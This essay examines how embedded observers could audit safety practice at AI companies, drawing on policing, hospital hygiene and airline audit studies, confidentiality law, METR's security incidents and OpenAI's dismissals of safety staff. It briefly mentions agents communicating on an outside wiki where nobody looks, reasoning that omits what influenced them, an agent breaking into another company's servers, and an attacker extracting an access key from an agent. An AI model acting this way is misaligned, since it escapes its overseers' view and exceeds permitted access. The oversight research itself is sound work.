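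Wu's best example for auditors concerns the chatbot, which answered questions by finding the transcript passages closest in meaning to the question. The laboratory's manager worried about a sentence reporting that Donald Trump wanted a wall on the southern U.S. border. If Trump was president when he said this, it was probably official policy, but otherwise it was his own opinion. The passage alone might not show whether he was president at the time, so the chatbot could present a private view as a country's position. Wu considered this an ethical problem, but the manager discussed it only as a performance problem, so an auditor who later searched the files for "ethics" or "risk" might never have found it.

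Wu proposes that a researcher keep an "ethnographic audit trail", a record of developers' work made while they are doing it. It would cover what the developers built, whom they consulted, which alternatives they discussed and how they chose one. Auditors could later use the record as evidence, and it could reveal risks that belong on the auditors' list of principles.

A trail like this would be valuable at a company that had to explain a disputed release, but Wu's study illustrates the idea without testing it as an audit. It covered one project at a small non-profit, and did not check any safety claims or compare the trail with an ordinary auditor's findings. Wu also helped with the research, drawing flowcharts of panel discussions and writing a script for one of the summarising models. This was a good way to learn how design decisions happen, but an auditor who did it would end up checking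 their own work. Wu acknowledges that laboratory studies need a firmer framework before regulators could standardise them. Wu also argues that every design decision is both technical and ethical, which may be true but doesn't help an observer choose what to write down.

### How many releases an observer needs to see

Suppose a company promises a safety review before every release but skips it for 5% of releases. The chance that 20 releases in a row all include a review is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so an observer who watches 20 releases has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one skipped review. With 60 releases, the chance rises to about 95%.

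An observer who sees no skipped reviews in 20 releases has only limited evidence that the company keeps its promise. If the company skipped reviews for 14% of releases, or roughly one in seven, the observer would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none, so the observer can rule out only rates above about 14% with 95% confidence. Being watched may also make staff more careful. If it halves the rate of skipping from 5% to 2.5%, an observer of 20 releases has only a 40% chance of seeing a skipped review.

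| Releases observed | Chance of seeing a skipped review if the rate is 5% | Chance if being watched halves the rate | Highest rate still plausible if the observer sees none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 14% |
| 60 | 95% | 78% | 5% |

The last column applies only to the rate while the observer is watching. If being watched halves the rate, the rate at other times could be twice as high.

The calculation also assumes that the observer sees a fair sample of releases and recognises every skipped review, and that one skip makes another no more or less likely. These assumptions will often be wrong for real companies. An observer who recognises only half of the skipped reviews has a 40% chance of finding one across 20 releases, the same as an observer whose presence halves the rate of skipping. Skipped reviews may also cluster in one part of a company. If 20 teams release equally often,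 and 19 always hold the review while one never does, the company still skips 5% of its reviews. But an observer who spends the whole stay with one team chosen at random has only a 5% chance of seeing any skipped reviews, however many releases they watch. Seeing one release from each team would give them a better chance.

Time is an even bigger obstacle. At the estimated rate of one major release every 110 days, watching 20 of them at one company would take about six years. Observers would have to include smaller, more frequent decisions, such as model updates, changes to a monitor or permission for staff to use a new model internally. But a company that is careless with a minor update may still be careful with a major launch.

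A document audit can check that every release has a sign-off, so observers should concentrate on how carefully staff review a release before signing. If an auditor finds signatures for all 60 releases, and observers attend 20 reviews and find that staff hadn't read the test results in five of them, the company has a problem that neither method would have revealed alone.

### Meetings, chat channels and AI agents

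The police forms would need a different unit of observation at an AI company. Mastrofski and colleagues suggest organising observation of managers around goals, issues, decisions or projects, because managers don't spend their days in short encounters with the public. An observer could follow one release decision from the first test result to the launch, through every meeting and message where people discuss it.

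A form for release meetings could borrow the police researchers' preference for questions that need little judgement:

- Did anyone with the power to delay the release attend?
- Had they opened the test report beforehand?
- Did anyone object, and did somebody answer the objection?
- What did the company do differently after the meeting?

Whether the review was adequate is a more important question than any of these, but two observers are less likely to agree on it. They can leave it for the analysis, when technical experts can read the notes and explain their reasoning. The observers could choose meetings by drawing a random sample from the company calendar and adding more from the week before each launch, much as Reiss added extra evening shifts. They would also need a way to hear about meetings that aren't on the calendar.

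Incidents are too rare for sampling, so observers should try to attend every incident review. People naturally tidy up a story once they know how it ended. An observer who was in the building when an alert came in can compare the review with notes from that day, which may include wrong guesses that staff later left out.

Chat channels keep messages with names and times attached, so a researcher could sample threads and code them in the same way as field notes. But people often move a difficult conversation to a call or a private message. It would be useful to count how often a thread about a safety problem ends with someone suggesting that they talk elsewhere. An observer who knows the team can then ask what happened next. Often the explanation will be ordinary, since talking is quicker than typing.

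AI agents increasingly do work that an observer might once have watched people do. A log can record each command an agent ran and each file it changed, which is more detail than anyone could note while shadowing an engineer. But the observer loses informal cues, such as complaints about a deadline or unease at a manager's question, that often explain why people did what they did. An agent's written reasoning only partly replaces these cues, because it may leave out what influenced the agent. Agents may also communicate where nobody thinks to look, as OpenAI's agents did when they shared tips on a German programming wiki.

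People still assign work to the agents and must approve at least some of it, so observers can study how they do both. Observers might take a random sample of 100 changes that agents made to a company's monitoring code and check the logs for how long each one waited for approval and whether the approver opened it. They could then sit with some of the approvers as they work and, right after a decision, ask what they checked. The police researchers questioned officers in the same way after an encounter. An engineer who approves 300 lines of code in 40 seconds may have a good reason, such as a set of automatic tests that has caught every serious mistake so far, or may be rushing because there are 60 more changes to approve that day.

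## Whether people behave differently when they are watched

The best-known warning about studying people at work comes from the lighting experiments that began at the Hawthorne plant in 1924. Engineers varied the artificial light in three departments where women assembled telephone relays and wound coils of wire, and recorded the women's output. The researchers made the changes on Mondays and told the workers about them. Near the end, they moved one group into a room with blacked-out windows and lowered the light in steps. For one day it fell to about a third of the artificial light the group had started with.

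Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, analysed records of the Hawthorne lighting experiments that they had found in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Most researchers had thought the figures were lost, and nobody had properly analysed them before. Output did not follow the pattern described in textbooks, where it rose after every change, even when the room got darker. The popular lesson drawn from that account was that people work harder whenever somebody studies them. Output did jump on Mondays when the lighting changed, but it jumped just as much on other Mondays, because Saturday output was always low. In the second year, output also rose in the two departments where the experiments had stopped.

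Levitt and List did find weaker signs of an effect. Output was 3 to 4% higher during the experiments than before them, but this difference disappeared when they compared days within the same month. Workers also responded slightly more to changes in artificial light, which they knew the researchers controlled, than to changes in daylight. But a typical change in artificial light altered output by less than 1%.

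Hawthorne is therefore poor evidence that watching people transforms how they work. It's not much better evidence that watching makes no difference, because the researchers also recorded output between experiments. The plant's later study of men wiring switching equipment is more useful, since the men kept holding down their output with an observer in the room.

### Acting better, hiding things and moving decisions

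Reactivity can take several forms, which cause different problems for an auditor. Staff may act better than usual, for example by reading a test report they would normally skim. They may hide something, such as by leaving a bad result off a slide. Or they may make a decision elsewhere, before the meeting the observer attends.

If staff act better because they are being watched, the observer still sees real work, but it is more careful than usual. Staff may instead hide things or move decisions to where the observer can't see them, and the observer then misses part of the work and may not realise it.

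### How much hospital staff react

Hospitals have some of the clearest measurements of people behaving better when watched, because electronic dispensers can count how often staff clean their hands when nobody is watching. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley et al., 2014) tracked dispensers and auditors in two hospital units for eight months. Staff used dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 for dispensers out of sight. The visible dispensers had averaged 1.07 the week before. The roughly threefold rise began after the auditor arrived and occurred in hallways, with no significant change inside patients' rooms.

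The effect also fades quickly. *Out of sight, out of mind*, a study of two transplant wards in Toronto by Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, found that hand cleaning rose about 2.5-fold in the room nearest the auditor and by less further away. It returned to normal within about an hour of the auditor leaving.

Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, estimated how much being watched raises a published compliance rate. A student watched staff in a German intensive care unit on ten mornings and found that they cleaned their hands 70% of the times they should have. Rahe and colleagues used the dispenser counts to estimate that the rate without an observer was about 53%. Their hourly averages (3.9 uses per patient with the student there and 2.6 without) imply a larger drop, to about 47%. On either figure, being watched cut the number of missed occasions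 by around two-fifths, close to the halving assumed in the skipped-review calculation.

People's behavior may also depend on who is watching. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded rates of 80 to 85% in the same unit over the years. Other things may have changed in that time, but staff plausibly make more effort for someone with authority. At an AI company, a famous safety researcher might see more careful work than an unknown doctoral student would.

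One would expect being watched to have a large effect on hand cleaning. According to the review *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, the effect depends partly on how easy it is to comply and how low compliance was to begin with. Cleaning one's hands takes seconds, and everybody on a ward knows the rule. Being watched can just as easily prompt an engineer to open a test report, but it won't make the engineer better at finding a flaw in it.

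### What police officers did in front of observers

The students who rode with officers for the Project on Policing Neighborhoods also noted when an officer seemed to be reacting to them. Spano (2002) reviewed their accounts of 729 shifts in *Potential Sources of Observer Bias in Observational Studies of Police*. Officers were more active than usual in 114 of the shifts and less active in about 20. In 59 of the 114, the officer said so. One dusted for fingerprints after a burglary because he thought the observer would find it interesting.

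*How Does Reactivity Affect Police Behavior?* (Spano, 2007) reports that much of this extra activity came early in the fieldwork. Some officers were showing off, while others worried that the observer was bored or would think them lazy. The true number of affected shifts is probably higher, since the students could record only the reactions they noticed.

People who do more when they are watched don't always behave better. When the sociologist John Van Maanen returned to a police force he had studied two years earlier, officers he knew pushed informants around to show him how many contacts they had. One officer threw a boy of ten or eleven to the pavement for a rude gesture that officers had routinely ignored on Van Maanen's first visit. These officers assumed he wanted to see "real" police work and performed for him. Staff at an AI company would presumably assume that an observer wants to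 see caution, and might raise objections they would normally keep to themselves.

Spano also describes an officer who drove to a call to show the observer some action, found colleagues using force, and left abruptly. Leaving looks more like an attempt to hide the incident than an improvement in behavior, and it kept the observer from seeing how the incident ended.

However, police have broken rules in front of observers since researchers began riding with them. In the 1950s, observers for the American Bar Foundation saw racially motivated beatings, and saw officers persuade witnesses that a kitchen colander was a lie detector. One observer spent his first shift drinking in bars with Milwaukee detectives. Observers also witnessed Reiss's 37 cases of excessive force. The sociologist William Westley had sat in a detective bureau for ten days when a sergeant hit a suspect and knocked him down.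 The sergeant immediately glanced at Westley and helped the man up. After that, the detectives discussed their cases openly and invited Westley on raids.

These cases are good evidence that an observer's presence doesn't stop people from doing what their colleagues consider normal. But they don't show how much more the officers would have done without an observer. Jerome Skolnick, who studied police in the 1960s, thought the demands of the job influenced officers far more than his presence did, but he also suspected the officers kept him from seeing the worst brutality.

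### Why time helps with habits but not with secrets

Behaving better than usual for an observer takes effort, and most people can't keep it up for long. Van Maanen found that by his third shift with officers, they had gone back to taking long breaks and talking about things other than police work. Busy people also have less attention to spare for an observer. For example, an officer kicking in a door during a drugs raid is thinking about who might be behind it.

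Routine actions may change least, because people do them without thinking. In the German hospital, staff cleaned their hands more often when the student was watching but used about the same amount of disinfectant each time. Colleagues also depend on one another's habits, so an engineer who suddenly insisted on a full review of every small change would hold up everyone else.

This favors long stays over repeated visits. After years of hygiene audits, staff in the German unit still reacted to each new one and stopped as soon as it ended. When an observer is there every day, people have no obvious moment to relax. But Spano warns that officers may become suspicious again late in a study, especially after the observer has seen something violent or delicate.

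Deliberate concealment doesn't wear off in the same way. How long it lasts depends on how often people have to repeat the lie. Spano recounts a study in which a researcher named Rasmussen spent time at a massage parlour to find out whether its staff sold sex. Staff he had befriended denied it, and people in the neighbourhood, including his barber, backed them up. They kept this up until an employee who assumed he already knew mentioned some of the encounters. Because several people had to keep lying about their daily work, Rasmussen only had to stay until one of them slipped.

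Managers who want to hide a single conversation about a launch from an observer need to succeed only once. The conversation might involve three people and take ten minutes, and even very busy people will find ten minutes if they could otherwise lose their jobs. A long stay may make the conversation easier to hide, because by then the managers know which days the observer works from home.

### How airlines watch their own pilots

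Airlines have made one of the most thorough attempts to reduce reactivity. In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots used their teamwork training on ordinary flights. Managers had seen pilots in simulators and on line checks, where an examiner assesses the crew during a flight, but pilots have every reason to behave well in both. Delta and the University of Texas therefore put observers in the cockpit's spare seat on more than 450 regular flights, a method that grew into the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) recall in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* that their biggest concern was whether pilots would behave normally.

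A guide by the American aviation regulator, the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), and the account by Klinect and colleagues describe much the same procedure:

1. Management and the pilots' union agree that nobody will use the observations to discipline a pilot. The LOSA Collaborative, which runs audits for airlines, refuses to work without a signed agreement.
2. They send every pilot a letter explaining the audit, at least a month before it starts.
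3. Management and the union each list the observers they would accept, and the airline chooses people who are on both lists. Most are its own pilots. They train for several days and practise with a standard form.
4. Before each flight the observer asks the crew for permission. If the crew refuses, the observer takes another flight and asks no questions.
5. During the flight the observer records the problems the crew faced, the errors they made and how they handled both. The observer interrupts only if the flight seems to be in serious and immediate danger, and leaves names, dates and flight numbers out of the notes.
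6. People from management and the pilots' side check the recorded errors against the airline's manuals and remove any that weren't errors. The analyst reports results for whole fleets or the whole airline.
7. The airline tells its pilots what the audit found and what it will change, then repeats the audit about three years later.

According to the FAA, pilots usually fly "by the book" on a line check, so examiners rarely see the shortcuts they take on other days. The FAA warns that pilots who regard a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) as spying will give an "angel" performance during it too. ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from the United Nations aviation agency, reports that early audits at more than ten airlines found crews working together quite differently from how training departments depicted it. This evidence comes mostly from people who developed or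 promoted the method, and it isn't a controlled comparison of the same crews.

The audits' findings are more persuasive. By 2013 the LOSA Collaborative had observations from more than 20,000 flights at over 70 airlines. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that observers recorded at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49% of the flights. Typical examples were running a checklist from memory or leaving out an altitude callout, and some crews openly discussed breaking a rule in front of the observer. Flights with no intentional departures averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, while those with two or more averaged 7.5. Careless crews may do more of both, but an airline would want to know either way. Continental Airlines changed its training after a 1996 audit and reported that a second audit in 2000 found 70% fewer landing approaches that failed to meet its standards.

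The 49% figure is strong evidence that people will break minor rules in front of an observer who can't get them into trouble. It is much weaker evidence about serious misconduct, since a pilot who had been drinking could turn the observer away. The protections also limit who sees the results, which an airline doesn't have to share even with the FAA. An observer whose job includes reporting incidents to the public couldn't promise AI staff the same discretion.

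The FAA also advises airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident before starting an audit, because pilots will be too sensitive to observation to behave normally. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's assessors may find staff unusually careful so soon after the Hugging Face break-in. But it would be unreasonable to expect the public to wait a year to learn whether the company had become safer.

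### When the discussion can move

Two pilots making a decision in flight can't go elsewhere to discuss it away from an observer, but staff at an AI company can switch to a private channel, make a call or go for a walk. LOSA's methods should therefore transfer best to work that has to happen in a particular place, such as handling alerts from a monitor.

For that kind of work, the company's logs could do what the dispensers did in hospitals. An observer could randomly choose which days to sit with the team that reviews alerts, then use the logs to compare those days with the rest. If staff review 95% of serious alerts within a day when the observer is there and 80% when the observer is away, 80% is the better guide to normal practice. Staff know about the logs too, but the logs run all the time, so staff have less reason to make a special effort on any one day.

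To detect hiding, the observer can compare what people say in a meeting with the original test results. Spano notes that people tend to give consistent but misleading answers early in fieldwork, so answers that match too closely are also worth checking. If five engineers describe the release process in nearly the same words, the process may be very clear, or they may all be repeating the company's official version.

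When a discussion has moved, the observer has to look for what it left behind:

- A question that people disagreed about last week takes two minutes to settle, and nobody repeats their objection.
- Staff refer to a conversation that the observer can't find in the calendar or in any channel.
- A safety channel goes quiet after the observer joins, although work on the subject continues.
- Short calls start to appear in the calendar just before the meetings that the observer attends.
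- More people decline to be observed as a launch approaches. In LOSA, many refusals are a sign that pilots don't trust the audit.

All of these can have innocent explanations. A team may move a conversation for security reasons or because it concerns a colleague's health. The observer therefore needs to know what was normal before the company announced the observation. Old calendars and message counts can help establish this.

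Tracing decisions backwards would also help. The observer could take 20 decisions from before the announcement and 20 from after it, and look for a record of people weighing the options in each. Suppose the observer finds one for 16 of the earlier decisions but only 9 of the later ones. The observer wouldn't know what people had said in the missing conversations, but could ask the participants separately about them and report how many decisions remained untraceable.

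## How observers protect staff and company secrets

Engineers will tell an observer little about a conversation missing from the records if they expect their manager to hear their answers. The observer therefore owes confidentiality to the staff who talk, and also to the company, which has let an outsider near its unreleased models, training methods and security weaknesses.

An observer's duty to protect staff often conflicts with the duty to protect company secrets. A company can protect its secrets best by supplying the observer's laptop, checking what leaves the building and recording who met whom. Each of these measures also helps a manager find out which employee complained.

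### Consent when the employer is watching

University researchers normally need informed consent, which means people understand the study and can refuse without suffering for it. Employees may find it hard to refuse a study that their chief executive has announced. If nine of the ten people on a team agree to take part, the manager may wonder why the tenth refused. Agreeing is risky too, because a manager who saw an engineer spend an hour with the observer can guess where an unflattering passage came from.

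The observer can reduce both risks by keeping refusals secret from everyone at the company, and by spending a similar amount of time with each person who agreed, including those with little to say. Staff should also be able to withdraw later. For example, an engineer who accepts an observer in release meetings in March can't know that her own mistake will be the main subject in June.

Meetings are harder to handle because the people in them may disagree about taking part. If one person refuses, the observer can attend and leave that person's words out of the notes. This works for a junior colleague who rarely speaks, but if the chair refuses, the notes will make little sense and the observer may have to stay away. A manager could use the right to refuse to keep an observer out of a particular meeting, so the observer should at least report how many refusals came from senior staff.

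Some terms of access prevent observers from offering staff confidentiality. Assessors from Apollo Research, for example, can't promise it to an OpenAI employee who isn't on the company's approved list, because they have to involve the company first.

### Why false names often fail

In 1958 the sociologists Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman published *Small Town in Mass Society*, about a village in New York State that they called Springdale. They gave its leading figures false names, but the residents recognised them all. At a Fourth of July parade soon afterwards, masked villagers rode by labelled with the pseudonyms. A manure spreader followed, with an effigy of the author bending over it.

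An AI safety team is small enough that colleagues can identify an unnamed member from a few details. Suppose a report quotes "a senior researcher on the monitoring team who opposed the launch". If the team has twelve members, four of them senior, and only one of the four attended the launch meeting, everyone on the team knows who it was. A pseudonym would hide the researcher from the public but not from their manager, who can affect their pay and promotion and is the reader most able to harm them.

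Observers can change identifying details, but this may mislead readers. For example, an objection from a policy adviser means something different from the same objection by the engineer who ran the test. It is safer to report counts, such as that staff hadn't read the results before five of twenty reviews. This identifies nobody, but it doesn't explain why they hadn't read them.

Ethnographers also commonly protect people by disguising the whole organisation, as Jackall did with his corporations. An auditor can't do this, because the public wants to know whether a particular company keeps its promises. Naming the company makes everyone inside it easier to identify, and only a handful of companies build frontier models.

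### When a court wants the notes

A court can order a researcher to break a promise of confidentiality. In the 1970s, police officers in the American city where John Van Maanen had done fieldwork sued a newspaper for libel over its account of police brutality. The newspaper's lawyers demanded Van Maanen's field notes. He refused, claiming a researcher's privilege that had little basis in law. He kept his word to the officers, but the notes might have helped the newspaper defend its story.

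Richard Leo, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, spent months in the early 1990s watching detectives question suspects at a large police department in California. He had promised the detectives confidentiality. When a defendant's lawyer demanded his evidence about one of the interrogations, Leo refused at first, but he testified after a judge threatened him with jail. He later argued that academic researchers should have a legal privilege protecting them from such orders.

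In 1993 a federal grand jury was investigating a raid by animal rights activists on laboratories at Washington State University. Prosecutors asked Rik Scarce, a doctoral student in sociology there, about activists he knew through his research, one of whom had stayed at his house. He refused to give answers that would have broken his promises of confidentiality, and a judge held him in contempt. He spent 159 days in jail, although nobody had charged him with a crime.

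The Belfast Project at Boston College had the most serious consequences for the people interviewed. Between 2001 and 2006, its researchers recorded former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland, promising to keep each recording sealed until the speaker died. In 2011 the British authorities used a treaty with the United States to seek recordings that might help solve the 1972 murder of Jean McConville. American courts ordered the college to hand over some interviews. Prosecutors later charged one former republican, Ivor Bell, but in 2019 a judge ruled the recordings unreliable as evidence and the jury acquitted him.

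The college's contract with the project's director promised confidentiality only as far as American law allowed, while the forms that interviewees signed left out that condition. The interviewees may have spoken more freely as a result, but they did not know the risk.

The people who wanted the evidence often had a good reason. Leo's testimony concerned how detectives had treated a man facing prosecution, and McConville's children had waited almost forty years for an answer. At an AI company, the demand might come from someone harmed by a model, a state regulator, a dismissed employee, or the company itself if it wanted to prove that an employee had leaked something. Refusing could protect the staff who talked to the observer, but could harm someone the company had wronged.

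Observers can limit what a court could obtain by using codes instead of names in their notes. They can store the list that links codes to people separately and destroy it on a date fixed before the study starts. Destroying the list once a lawsuit looks likely could be a crime.

Destroying the notes themselves also destroys evidence that an observer may need to defend a finding. The sociologist Alice Goffman, who studied young Black men in Philadelphia, many of them wanted by the police, destroyed her notes so that no court could get them. When critics later questioned parts of her book *On the Run* (2014), she could not use the notes to answer them. An auditor would be in a worse position, because a company that disputes a finding will ask for evidence.

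### What the legal shields cover

American researchers have two main legal protections against such orders. US health agencies, chiefly the National Institutes of Health, issue Certificates of Confidentiality. A certificate forbids researchers to reveal a participant's identity in court or any other official proceeding unless the participant agrees. Research that the institutes fund gets one automatically. Other researchers can apply, but their work must concern health. A study of whether an AI developer keeps its promises probably wouldn't qualify, though a study of exhaustion among its safety staff might. A certificate also doesn't override laws that require researchers to report, for example, child abuse or an infectious disease.

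The other legal protection covers research funded by the Justice Department's research and statistics agencies. Courts cannot demand information that identifies a participant or use it as evidence without that person's consent. The department funded the Project on Policing Neighborhoods, so that project's observers could make firmer promises of confidentiality than Leo or Scarce. The protection does not cover information about planned crimes. An observer at an AI company could rely on it only if the department funded the study.

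The outside assessments of 2026 would probably fall under neither. Even where a shield applies, it protects research participants but not trade secrets, and an American shield may not help with a demand made in another country. A shield also doesn't stop an employer from reading notes on a laptop the employer owns.

A contract could partly protect the observer's notes. The company could promise never to seek notes that identify its staff, and to pay the observer's legal costs if anyone else did. The contract would not bind prosecutors or courts, so the observer should tell staff plainly about the remaining risk before they agree to talk.

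### When an observer sees something dangerous

Van Maanen saw officers beat people and neither stopped nor reported them. Reporting them would have ended the study and broken his promise to officers who had let him ride with them. But a book published years later does not help a person beaten in the back of a police van. Reiss published how often his observers saw excessive force without naming the officers. Louise Westmarland, who accompanied British police in the 1990s, wrote in 2001 about how hard it is to decide when a researcher should report police violence.

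Observers at an AI company would face this decision less often, but more people could be at risk. Suppose an observer is sitting with the night team when a monitor shows that an agent has broken into another company's servers, and the engineer on duty decides to deal with it in the morning. This could be the start of something like the Hugging Face break-in or a planned exercise that the observer wasn't told about, and a social scientist would have trouble telling which.

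An observer who has to work out the rules that night will probably get them wrong. The agreement with the company should settle several things in advance:

- What counts as imminent danger, with examples, such as an agent acting outside the company's control.
- Which technical expert, outside the team concerned, can tell the observer quickly whether the danger is real.
- Whom at the company the observer must tell first, and how many hours that person has to act.
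- Which public authority the observer may then contact, and how much technical detail they may pass on.
- That the company won't end the observer's access because of a report made in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

Observers should handle lesser wrongdoing differently. If someone switches off a monitor for an afternoon, the observer can include the lapse in the findings without naming the person. If the observer reported every such lapse to managers, staff would soon start hiding them from the observer.

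Some cases will fall between these examples. One afternoon without a monitor may be harmless, but a weekly lapse on the company's most capable model may not be. The observer could raise the pattern with someone senior without naming the people who revealed it, though in a small team the senior person might guess who they were.

Staff need to hear about these exceptions before they agree to talk. Some will say less as a result, but they would say much less if an observer promised complete secrecy and then broke the promise.

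### Keeping the company's secrets

Companies have good reason to ask how well an outsider will protect what they learn. In a post on its security, METR (2026) sorts company data into four categories, from published results to highly sensitive information, which includes training processes, release dates and internal incidents. A social scientist observing staff does not need access to an unreleased model, but one who sits in on release meetings will hear about release dates and incidents within days. They would therefore need much the same vetting as a technical evaluator.

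According to its February account of how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) checks the background and references of new staff, then trains each of them individually, with a colleague playing someone who asks awkward questions. Its policy has six levels of confidentiality, and each document and chat channel has its level as a prefix. Only the people evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

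The policy also covers less obvious leaks. A calendar entry shown on the screen outside a meeting room can give away a project. Saying "we don't have access to that model" can reveal, by elimination, which models METR does have access to. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews them.

Some of these rules restrict what METR's staff can say about the companies. They must not use non-public information to comment on a developer, and outside official communications they should avoid sweeping judgements, such as saying that no laboratory is close to some capability. These restrictions protect secrets, but the people who know most about a company may have to keep quiet while others argue about it in public. The secrecy can also extend to the findings. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications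 and legal team had to approve the resulting post.

METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026 despite its precautions. In March a researcher put an AI-written app on a personal cloud server, where a bug silently switched off the login check. An attacker asked the agent running there for its access key, then used the key for three weeks. METR estimates the stolen computing credits were worth about $600,000. It took a while to notice the theft, partly because its ordinary tests also use a lot of computing and partly because it got the credits free, so it had no bill to check.

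In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. During the same period, METR had accidentally left open a route to a database of unpublished evaluation data. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but somebody had mistakenly included some material from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR found no evidence that the attackers had used it, and believes that no sensitive information leaked in either incident. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems.

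METR deserves credit for describing its mistakes in detail. But a small nonprofit that holds several AI developers' secrets is an attractive target for attackers, and a university department with one shared IT officer would be easier to breach.

A developer could reasonably insist that observers work only on its computers. This is mostly an inconvenience for evaluators testing a model, but it could break the confidentiality promised to staff who talk to an observer about their managers, because the company's administrators can usually read what is on its machines, including the observer's notes.

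Observers could divide their notes. Technical details would stay on the company's computer, while an account of who said what would go on a device controlled by the observer's own organisation, with code words for anything secret. The company would worry about what was on the second device, so an outside reviewer acceptable to both sides could check it for trade secrets and tell the company only whether it contained any. This would be slow and cost money, but the two sides would have to trust the reviewer rather than each other.

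Companies will also want to stop observers from taking what they learn to a rival, and could require a waiting period before an observer works at another developer. If an observer spends six months at one company and must then wait twelve before starting at the next, they can observe for only a third of the time. Few people combine fieldwork skills with enough technical knowledge, so long waiting periods could leave most companies without observers. METR works with several developers at once and relies on internal barriers between projects. For an observer who wants to compare companies, a narrower ban on sharing technical secrets would make more sense than a ban on working elsewhere.

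### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 1 October that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

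OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to the company, each had broken the rules more than once, and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not publish the details. The company did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

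The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denied sharing any. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

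In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak followed them as they stood. They say that Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked for its removal, but the IT department failed to act. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

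Outsiders can't determine who is right. The researchers are defending their own conduct, and OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it can't fairly publish. METR declined to comment to NPR. Both accounts could be partly true, since a written policy can be clear while people follow looser habits in an urgent investigation. An observer inside the company at the time might have recorded which habits managers knew about and accepted.

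Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators, and in November it announced a new agreement with METR. The November agreements restrict whom some assessors can talk to, but no public evidence connects those restrictions with the dismissals.

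The effect on other staff is the same whoever is right. An engineer who sees even a small chance of being fired for talking to an evaluator has little to gain from doing so. The letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak. That claim comes from people the company had just dismissed, and no published survey tests it. But OpenAI's decision to keep the details private, even if proper, left its remaining staff to guess what the three had done wrong.

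Written rules would help more than assurances that the company values openness. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules could list what staff may tell an embedded observer freely, what needs approval and what they must never share, such as passwords or model weights. The company would promise not to punish staff for sharing what the rules let them share freely, much as airlines promise not to discipline pilots over what observers record. Somebody outside the employee's chain of command would have to decide disputed cases, because a manager embarrassed by a disclosure is likely to rule that it needed approval.

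### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and update the person each month on the status of their report.

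To be protected under California's SB 53, an employee has to report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. An outside evaluator such as METR isn't on the list, even when the company has invited the evaluator in. Most of what an observer hopes to hear is about problems like rushed release reviews. An engineer who tells an observer about one would probably have no protection, both because the observer isn't on the list and because a rushed review may fall far short of a catastrophic risk.

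Since 2016, federal trade secrets law has protected staff, contractors and observers who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't cover disclosures to a newspaper or another evaluator, and it may not cover reports of careless safety work, which is often legal. In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would give AI whistleblowers, including independent contractors, specific federal protection.

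Protection is wider in Europe, where the EU's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and cover employees, contractors and people who work under contractors. An embedded observer there could probably use the rules to report a breach to the authorities. But the rules were written for reporting breaches, so an employee who merely explains to a researcher how decisions get made would usually have to rely on the company's promise.

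Lawmakers could close part of this gap by also protecting staff who talk to independent evaluators their company has admitted. The protection would need to cover honest answers about ordinary work as well as warnings of catastrophe. It could still exclude model weights and other secrets that an observer does not need.

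## How funding, selection and length of stay affect independence

An engineer may take a risk by telling an observer about a rushed release review, only for the observer to leave it out of the report. This can happen without a bribe, because the observer's employer may be hoping for another contract, or the observer may have sat through so many ten-minute reviews that ten minutes no longer seems short.

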